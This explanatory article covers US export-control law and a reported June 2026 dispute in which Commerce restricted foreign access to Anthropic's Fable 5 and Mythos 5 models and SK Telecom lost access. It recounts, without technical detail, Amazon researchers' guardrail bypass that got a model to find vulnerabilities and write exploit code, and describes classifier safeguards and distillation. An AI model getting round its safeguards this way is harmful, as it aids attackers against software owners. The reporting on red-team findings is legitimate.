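# Export controls and access restrictions on domestic AI developers that share technology with foreign-linked firms

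## What are export controls, and what does an AI company transfer?

Export controls are laws that require government permission to transfer certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. Governments apply them to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which have civilian applications but can also serve armies, terrorists or weapons programmes. Examples of dual-use items include chemicals, machine tools, computer chips and encryption software. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department extended such controls to a commercial AI service by requiring Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called the step unprecedented.

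Commerce cited no AI statute for this, only the general law of export control. That law can bind a domestic developer because it regulates the sender. The US government has little direct power over a company in Seoul or Shenzhen, but it can forbid the American supplier to deliver. In the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, Congress directs the President to control exports regardless of the arrangement behind them, including purchase orders, voluntary decisions, arrangements between two branches of one company, and joint ventures. A developer that gives a foreign partner free early access to a product is therefore in the same position as one that sells it. The law governs who may receive a model, not how a company trains or tests it. For a company with customers in most countries and foreign engineers on its staff, this can amount to regulating the business.

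### From the statute to the penalty

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its purposes include preserving American military superiority and keeping items from being used in weapons programmes, terrorism and attempts to disrupt critical infrastructure. The last of these is the most relevant to AI models that can find software flaws. Under the Act, the government is to use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy". Congress also acknowledged in the Act's statement of policy that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when foreign suppliers offer the same item widely.

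The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the President the power to control exports, which the President exercises largely through the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to keep a list of controlled items and a list of threatening foreign persons and end uses, and to require licences and attach conditions to them. The Secretary must also tell people when they need a licence, either by changing a regulation or by individual notice. Individual notice is the basis for the "is-informed letter", which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company.

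A company that wants to send an item abroad first asks whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction. Items are commodities, software and technology, and technology includes the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. BIS's *Part 734* covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and foreign-made products that contain enough controlled US content (ordinarily more than 10 or 25 per cent of the value, depending on the destination). It excludes published information and software and the results of fundamental research. BIS therefore arguably lacks jurisdiction over a model whose weights anyone may download, but it has jurisdiction over one whose weights the developer keeps secret.

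An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person needs permission only if the regulations require it, which depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, and on related conduct such as financing a weapons project. Anthropic's two models were in this position until June 2026. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that no export restriction had previously applied to access to them.

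If the rules require a licence, the company may qualify for a "license exception", a standing permission with published conditions. Otherwise it must apply to BIS. Commerce reviews applications with the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have votes on the interagency Operating Committee, and Justice joins them for encryption. If BIS intends to refuse, it sends a letter with its reasons, and under BIS's definitions the applicant then has 45 days to persuade the agency otherwise. BIS can also grant a licence with conditions, and suspend or revoke it later. Because the company must get the licence first, the requirement works as a ban on an online service that runs around the clock, from the day it takes effect until BIS grants the licence.

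Under the U.S. Code, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Secretary can also impose a civil fine for each violation, wilful or not, of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Stony Brook University notes that the government raises the $300,000 figure every year for inflation. The accused company has a right to a hearing before the agency imposes any civil penalty. The same provision allows another civil penalty, a ban on exporting any controlled item, which would probably matter more to a large AI developer than the fines.

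### Exports that never leave the country

The simplest kind of export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", including by email attachment or file transfer. Sending a controlled file to someone in Seoul is an export even if the recipient is a US citizen, because the file has left the country.

A reexport is the shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another. If the company in Seoul sends American software to its branch in Hanoi, it has reexported the software, and the EAR still apply although neither party is American. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, such as when the Seoul company gives the software to another South Korean firm or moves it from customer service to military work. Because the EAR cover both, BIS can control an item after the first sale, and an American supplier has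 to consider its customer's customers.

The deemed export is the least intuitive of the definitions and perhaps the most intrusive for AI companies. When someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer who was born in China but has since become a Canadian citizen is therefore treated as an export to Canada. "Release" includes letting the person inspect something that reveals the technology, and telling them about it in speech or writing. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to the rules, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. A company can therefore export technology to a dozen countries in one meeting in California, if the technology needs a licence for those countries.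 The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form in which most software is distributed.

All of this depends on who is a "foreign person". Under the U.S. Code, the term covers every individual except US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and certain protected individuals such as refugees. It also covers foreign governments and any company or other body that is not incorporated in the United States or organised to do business there. On the wording of the company test, a Korean telecoms group is a foreign person but its subsidiary incorporated in Delaware is not, even if the group owns every share. The subsidiary's Korean employees are still foreign persons unless they hold green cards or protected status, so the company may receive controlled technology that some of its own staff may not see.

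Most press reports on the June 2026 order, including *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), used the term "foreign nationals". Just Security at one point used the still looser "non-U.S. national". "Foreign national" is legally acceptable because BIS treats it as a synonym of "foreign person". But a French citizen with a green card is a foreign national in ordinary English and not under the EAR. At an AI laboratory with many immigrants on its staff, this distinction determines who can keep working on a restricted model.

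### Four ways to trigger a licence requirement

The best-known controls apply to specific items. BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a code and a reason for control, and exporters check the entry against a chart of countries to see whether they need a licence. Model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training, were on this list for a time. In January 2025, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The entry for weights, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The entry had little effect. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS's head told enforcement officials not to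 apply it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported. The entry nevertheless stayed on the list, and BIS's definitions still referred to it in August 2026. Commerce formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Hamamoto (2026), a columnist for the Japanese company TIMEWELL.

A destination control depends on where an item is going. The United States embargoes the Crimea region of Ukraine, for example, so any item subject to the EAR needs a licence to go there unless a specific exception applies. This includes an office program that could be sent to Poland without a licence.

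BIS uses the Entity List to control transfers to named parties that the government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, is a prominent example. Each entry specifies which items require a licence and how BIS will review applications. Licence exceptions are almost never available. A committee chaired by Commerce, with members from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, generally decides which parties to add or remove. BIS can also list an address without naming a firm, either because several listed firms share it or because the name of the firm there is unknown.

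An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with the item. BIS's *§ 744.1 General provisions* bars exporters from sending items to defined nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons activities without authorisation. A common laboratory pump may therefore need a licence if it is going to a nerve-agent plant, even if it would not need one for a dairy in the same country. BIS also restricts specified items when they are going to a military end use or a military end user. The general prohibition behind these controls applies to a person who acts "knowingly", which BIS defines to include being aware that something is highly probable. BIS infers this awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts, so a supplier does not protect itself by declining to ask about the end use.

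Suppose a South Korean company wants to use an American AI model. The model is not on the Commerce Control List, South Korea is not under embargo, and the company is not on the Entity List, so controls based on the item, the destination or the customer's name would not block the transfer. If officials in Washington suspect that the company has ties to China, the published rules leave them mainly with end-use controls, which require some evidence of a forbidden use or user. Letters to individual companies can impose restrictions where the published rules do not, which partly explains why the government's measures of June 2026 were instructions to one company rather than a new rule.

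### Weights, know-how and hosted access

An AI company can export three quite different things, which reports tend to group together as "the model" or "the technology". They differ in what the recipient can do afterwards.

Model weights are files, and anyone who has them, along with enough suitable chips and the software to run them, can use the model without the developer. The holder can copy the weights, run them in private, and train them further, including to remove the developer's built-in refusals. The developer cannot see any of this and cannot take the files back. Weights are the easiest of the three to fit into export rules, since sending them abroad looks like any other transmission of a file. However, a company may store unclassified software or technology on a foreign server without exporting it, if it uses strong end-to-end encryption and does not intentionally choose a server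 in certain countries. To run the model there, it would have to decrypt the weights. Showing weights to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is a harder case, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, and weights do not resemble any of these very closely. When BIS controlled weights in 2025, it put them in an entry with the letter E, which it uses for technology.

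Technical know-how is the knowledge of how to make a model, including training methods, the selection and cleaning of data, the engineering of large computing clusters, and which experiments failed. The recipient still has to build its own system, but if it has chips, data and staff, know-how makes that system and later ones faster and cheaper to build. Know-how passes through conversation as well as documents and code, so a joint research project or a customised product for a foreign partner may transfer some of it even if nobody sends a file. It fits the EAR's definition of technology fairly well, at least where it concerns an item that the EAR cover. The developer cannot take it back when a contract ends, because people remember what they have learned.

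Nearly all customers of a closed model receive hosted access. The customer sends text or files through an app or a programming interface, the model runs on servers that the provider controls, and the output comes back. The customer can use and keep the output, which could be a marketing plan or a list of exploitable flaws in a rival's software, but cannot copy or inspect the model's weights. The provider can log requests, refuse some of them, limit their volume and close the account. These protections are imperfect. A user may find a guardrail bypass, which is a way to make the model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A user may also collect outputs in bulk and train another model on them. This method, called distillation, passes on part of the original model's ability without transferring its weights.

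Export law is hard to apply to hosted access. Hoefer observes that the legal authorities for export controls developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, and asks whether the export, when a model answers a request, would be the weights, the computation, or the capability itself. Mayer Brown similarly distinguishes among a model's weights or source code, the model itself, and remote access to it. It notes that Commerce had consistently not treated remote access to software as an export when no technology or source code was transferred. The June 2026 order took the opposite position, and its legal basis is disputed.

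A government that wants to control weights or know-how has to act before the transfer, because nobody can undo it afterwards. Hosted access, however, lasts only as long as the provider allows it, so a government can still order the provider to cut off a customer after months of use, though it cannot retrieve outputs the customer has saved.

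## What happened between Anthropic, SK Telecom and the US government in June 2026?

The US government made two demands of Anthropic within a few weeks. It first asked the company to cut off a customer, the South Korean mobile carrier SK Telecom, and Anthropic did so. Then, on June 12, it required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Reporters could quote letters and company statements about the second demand, but nearly everything about the first comes from anonymous sources.

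### A model for selected partners

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in early April. The model can find unknown flaws in software and chain several into a working attack, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release to the public. The company gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers find them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction based on interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides, reports that the programme began with 12 launch partners, all US technology or financial firms. Amazon and Microsoft were among them. Anthropic then added about 40 more US software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

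Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The Trump administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Cooperation over Mythos improved relations, but the two sides soon disagreed over how many organisations should have access to it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the government opposed wider access because Anthropic lacked the computing capacity. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (May 1, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that computing capacity was "not a constraint" and described the talks about adding partners as collaborative.

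Foreign governments and companies also wanted to check their software with Mythos. Some weeks before the June crisis, Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials about roughly 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that Anthropic had expanded the list. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, drawing on the same Post story, reports that the 50 already had access when officials learned of them, which is worse for Anthropic. The Post reported that a South Korean telecoms company was one of the 50. If so, the partner the administration later objected to was not on the list it had approved.

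On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries including power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic did not name the organisations.

These figures probably describe a single expansion, though they look inconsistent. The 111 organisations and the later 50 make about 161, which is close to "approximately 150". Adding the 50 or so original partners gives roughly the 200 reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The "50 more" are probably not the original partners from April, because those were American companies and Anthropic had chosen most of them in consultation with the security agencies. None of these reports explains how the figures fit together.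 The difference between 161 and 150 may be due to rounding, or some organisations may have dropped out.

### The removal of SK Telecom

The Post did not name the telecoms company, but Wired identified it as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. On this account, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access shortly after the expansion, citing alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately. A source close to Anthropic, who did not name the customer, told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off "a global telecommunications company" and that Anthropic had quickly done so.

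The dates are less certain. Tom's Hardware places the removal between June 2 and June 12. Herrera and Nolan's source, who spoke no later than June 18, said the request came "several weeks" earlier, which would be before Anthropic announced the expansion. Both accounts could be roughly right if SK Telecom was already using the model before the announcement.

It is also unclear which model SK Telecom had. Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, reports that the China-linked entities had early access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the two models the government later put under controls. But Anthropic's June 2 announcement was about Mythos Preview, and the company did not release Mythos 5 until a week later. SK Telecom therefore probably lost access to an earlier model and may never have used either of the controlled ones.

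Accounts differ on whether the government threatened Anthropic at this point. The White House told Axios that it first threatened export controls after learning that Mythos had gone to an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also quotes a source close to Anthropic, who said the company revoked access without any such threat. Wired's reporting supports the source's account. The Washington Post's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access, which could reconcile the two accounts. Officials may have discussed the controls among themselves without telling Anthropic, although that would not be a threat in the ordinary sense.

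SK Telecom said that "there is no basis for considering our company to be linked with China", and told a Korean newspaper that the anonymous claims lacked verified facts. 서 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹…통신3사 "연관 없다"*, a report on the news site iNews24, says that the Post relied on two anonymous White House officials, and that South Korea's other two carriers, KT and LG U+, also denied any connection with the affair. SK Telecom itself does little business in China, and Tom's Hardware attributes the American concern to the wider interests of its parent, SK Group. Yet SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, received Mythos in the same expansion, and the article mentions no request to remove it. On June 17, while still negotiating with Washington, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry that publicly named SK Telecom as one of Anthropic's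 local partners.

### Fable 5 and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Anthropic said it now had the safeguards that general access to such abilities would require. A week earlier, in its Glasswing announcement, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them.

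The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that appear to seek or give help with an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who slipped past them would most likely reach something harmless. Anthropic also said at the launch that probably no model could be made fully resistant to guardrail bypasses.

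A person close to the company said the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But an administration official said that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). One agency may have cleared the model while another wanted it held back. The Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage and protects classified networks, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

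At a Senate hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd. An unnamed US official later confirmed part of the story in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), saying that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run a test together in which Mythos found certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model had exploited them in that time, so Warner's claim goes further than the official's account. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stresses that the agencies were testing their own defences and that nobody had broken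 in from outside. The test may explain some of the alarm among security officials, but neither article says that it led to the export controls.

The immediate cause was a guardrail bypass that researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found while testing Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, he also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not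 only Anthropic's.

Two sources familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan this version, in which the warning reached the government almost by accident. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Politico's source said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon's public statement says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks, which is closer to Politico's version but does not confirm it.

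### The letter of June 12

Friday, June 12 began with White House meetings involving President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to a Wall Street Journal account in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. Politico described a series of tense calls that day and the day before. According to a summary of that report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the calls were between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and three officials: Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards as a whole. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

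The two sides describe the pace of these talks differently. A senior White House official told Politico that the government turned to the controls only after hours of "begging them" to cooperate had failed. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had no earlier sign that the government saw Fable 5 as a national security threat, and that it then had 90 minutes to act. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane, treats the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the letter. Herrera and Nolan place the deadline before the letter, as an ultimatum to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. The known times fit their version better. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. It took the models offline by 10 p.m., more than three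 hours after a 90-minute limit would have expired.

Lutnick's letter required a licence for the export, reexport or in-country transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any destination outside the United States, and for their release to any foreign person inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that the stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be accurate, since a letter can name a type of user as a risk without identifying an incident.

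Anthropic also cut off Americans, which the order did not require, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed online. In a statement that evening, Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said that a narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a fair and transparent process.

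### From the shutdown to the withdrawal

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend. On Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions, and the number of signatories later passed 100. The Commerce Department met with Anthropic's staff on Monday, June 15, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans wrote to Lutnick to ask what risk his department had seen, what analysis it had done beforehand, and whether Anthropic's models really differed from others. Duncan wrote that the government had still given no official explanation at that point.

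Others later took over the negotiations. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a "hands-off role" that helped reduce friction, according to people familiar with the talks (Bloomberg, cited in Fortune, 2026).

The government first eased the restrictions on June 26. A letter from Lutnick, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. The annex covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but he kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions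 on Fable 5 remained, so the government cleared the version with fewer safeguards first. This makes sense if its main concern was who could use the models, because it could name every recipient of Mythos 5 but not every buyer of a product on general sale.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls he had imposed on both models on June 12, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on July 1. He addressed his letter to Brown rather than Amodei. According to Spencer Fane, it records three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and proactively address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not define what would count as a breach, and it did not provide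 for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

In a more detailed announcement the same day, Anthropic committed to giving government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, telling officials quickly about significant bypasses, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. It also said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. It described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the package was needed to get the controls lifted. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) likewise found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

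The only visible technical change was a new classifier that, by Anthropic's measurements, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also stops more harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, Commerce's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department acted against the model.

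Not all foreign Glasswing partners regained access when Fable 5 returned. By June 30, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations, and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other domestic and international partners. The law no longer required a licence, but Anthropic still involved officials in deciding who could join.

### Why did the government act?

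The day after the shutdown, the Semafor news article *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti relied on one unnamed person and could not establish the group's identity, how it had obtained access, or how the White House had found out. The Post's story about a South Korean telecoms company appeared two days later, and Gizmodo took the two reports to describe the same case. That is plausible, but neither SK Telecom nor any official has confirmed it in these reports. Nolan's summary of the Semafor article also claims that the group used the bypass Amazon discovered. Albergotti's article does not contain this claim, and a Glasswing member would hardly have needed a bypass when it already had a model with fewer safeguards.

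An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House did not raise Chinese access to Mythos in the conversations about the bypass and the export controls. Anthropic also prohibits use of its products from within China. The spokesperson's statement does not cover the earlier request to remove the telecoms company, and officials could have had a suspicion that they did not mention. The timing is a bigger problem for the idea that this suspicion led to the controls. Anthropic had already cut off the telecoms company, and according to the Post, officials had dropped the idea of controls for that reason. The suspicion can explain why officials had export controls in mind and trusted Anthropic less, but something else must have happened to make them act on June 12.

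David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and the administration's former AI and crypto "czar", attributed the controls to the bypass in a post on X on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the bypass, that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had reluctantly issued the controls after Amodei refused. Unnamed officials said similar things to several outlets, and Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that one accused the company of "recklessness". Anthropic agrees that the bypass led to the order but disputes how serious it was, saying that less capable models could produce the same results. A source close to the company told Axios that it had not refused to resolve the issue. The disagreement over whether Amodei refused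 may partly be one of interpretation. He was arguing that the finding was minor, and officials who wanted the model fixed or withdrawn that afternoon could easily have taken this as a refusal.

The bypass does not fully explain the order. It was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. The official who spoke to Axios on June 12 said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Sacks, by contrast, said that Fable could return as soon as Anthropic fixed the bypass, which was the only one of the two conditions that Anthropic could have met on its own.

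Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Herrera and Nolan write that the dispute had deepened hostility to the company among Trump's technology officials and helped create the conditions for the decision. Dean Ball, a policy specialist who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security. Neither they nor Ball cited an official who gave the dispute as a reason. Sacks called attempts to connect the order to the dispute "wrong", and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was completely unrelated.

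Officials would deny such a motive whether or not they had it, so their denials are weak evidence. But the administration had approved 111 new Mythos users after the Pentagon dispute, which a government looking for ways to hurt the company would be unlikely to do. Still, officials described the June conflict to Axios in personal terms. One said "They screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude by Anthropic might settle the matter. Bad relations probably affected how officials received Amodei's arguments on June 12, but it doesn't follow that the Pentagon dispute caused the order.

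The explanations are compatible, and a combination of them fits most of the evidence. Officials had considered export controls over SK Telecom, the NSA wanted them anyway, and Amazon's warning then gave the administration an occasion to use them against a company it already distrusted. Gizmodo reads the Post's story this way and notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. Because the story makes Amazon's tip look less decisive than earlier reports did, his ownership is a reason to treat it with care, but it isn't evidence that the Post got anything wrong.

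### What is documented and what is not

Anthropic's dated announcements establish the expansion of Glasswing, the release of the two models, the shutdown and the return. Reporters at several outlets saw Lutnick's letters and described the terms consistently, and Lutnick announced the withdrawal himself. Sacks spoke on the record, but he was defending a decision by the administration he advises, so his account is better evidence of the government's position than of what Amodei said on the phone.

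Unnamed people supplied the details about the list of 111 organisations, the 50 later additions, the NSA's lobbying, the 90-minute deadline and the content of the calls. Some of the account is still fairly reliable, because sources on both sides agree that the government objected to a foreign telecoms company and that Anthropic removed it, though they had little reason to agree that month. The identification of the company as SK Telecom rests on Wired's reporting. The allegation that it has ties to China comes only from unnamed officials, who gave no evidence in these reports. The passages that reporters quoted from Lutnick's letters don't mention SK Telecom, so the link between its removal and the export controls also depends on what those officials told the press.

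## When does a foreign company count as linked to China?

US law has no single test for whether a company outside China has ties to China. The US government and Anthropic have each written rules about Chinese ownership and control, largely to stop companies from getting around restrictions through subsidiaries. SK Telecom appears to comply with all of them. The case against it therefore depends on its old partnership with a Chinese carrier, its parent group's business interests, and perhaps its exposure to hackers, none of which is a ground for exclusion under any published rule.

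### Incorporation and headquarters

The simplest test is the place of incorporation. The EAR use it to decide whether a company is a foreign person, and anyone can check it in a public register. But it is easy to get around, because a Chinese group can set up a company in Singapore and buy through it.

A stricter test depends on where a company's ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters. BIS used this test in a November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule concerns data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. On this test the Singapore company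 counts as Chinese. A Korean company with a Chinese minority shareholder usually does not, even if that shareholder has considerable influence.

### BIS's 50 per cent rule

Until 2025, BIS's Entity List restrictions applied only to the parties named on the list, so an unlisted subsidiary could often buy what its listed parent could not. On September 30, 2025, BIS published the affiliates rule, also known as the 50 per cent rule, to close this gap. The rule automatically extends the restrictions to any entity in which listed parties own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly, alone or together (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

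Kharon, a company that sells data for sanctions and export checks, explains that the rule also counts owners on BIS's list of military end users and some owners under Treasury sanctions, and adds their shares together. If one listed company owns 25 per cent of a firm and another owns 25 per cent, the firm needs the same licences as if it were on a list itself. BIS applies the 50 per cent test separately at each level of ownership. Suppose two listed companies own 35 and 15 per cent of company C, and C owns half of company D. C reaches the threshold, so BIS treats it as restricted. D is then restricted because C owns half of it, even though the listed companies' combined economic interest in D is only 25 per cent.

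The rule extends only from a listed owner to the companies it owns, not to the owner's parent, and it does not cover companies in the United States. It depends on ownership rather than control, so a firm that is 49 per cent owned by a listed company is outside the automatic restriction even if that company chooses most of its directors. However, BIS treats a significant minority stake as a "red flag" that requires the exporter to investigate further. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer must find out how much, and must get a licence if it cannot.

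BIS wrote the rule with listed Chinese companies in mind, but it applies based on whether a firm's owner is listed, not whether the owner is Chinese. It therefore restricts a firm owned by a listed Russian company but does not affect one wholly owned by an unlisted Chinese company.

The rule was in force only briefly before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, after trade talks with China. Days before the suspension was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to January 10, 2027. The rule therefore did not apply when Anthropic cut off SK Telecom in June 2026, and it does not apply as of early December. It will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again.

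In a matching move on November 9, China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 US entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry said the extension was part of carrying out what the two countries had agreed in trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Bessent had signalled the American extension in September and, according to Kharon, cited efforts to reach a broader deal with China. BIS's clearest test of who counts as an affiliate is thus also a bargaining chip, which makes it a poor basis for a company's long-term plans.

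In the meantime, supplying a subsidiary that acts as a front for a listed company would probably still break the existing rules, and BIS encourages exporters to run extra checks on any known subsidiary, sister company or parent of a listed company.

### Anthropic's ownership policy

Anthropic closed a similar gap in its own terms a few weeks before BIS did. The terms already prohibited use of its services in China, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on September 4, barred any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not allow its products, wherever the organisation operates. This includes companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place.

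Anthropic's main argument was that the Chinese state can legally require companies under its control to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that their managers would find it hard to refuse even if they wanted to. Anthropic also worried that such companies would use its models for military applications, or copy the models' abilities through distillation. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the policy the first by a US AI company to limit sales to China. Anthropic's terms already excluded users in China, so the new part was the ownership test.

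Anthropic's test is broader than BIS's because the Chinese owner does not have to be on any list, but its numerical threshold is very slightly narrower. A joint venture split equally between a Korean and a Chinese company is not "more than" 50 per cent Chinese, whereas the BIS rule would cover it if the Chinese partner were listed. However, Anthropic gives majority ownership only as an example of control, so it can also refuse a company with a smaller Chinese stake. The policy had been in place for about nine months when Anthropic announced the expansion of Project Glasswing that included SK Telecom, so it presumably thought the carrier complied.

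### SK Telecom's ties to China

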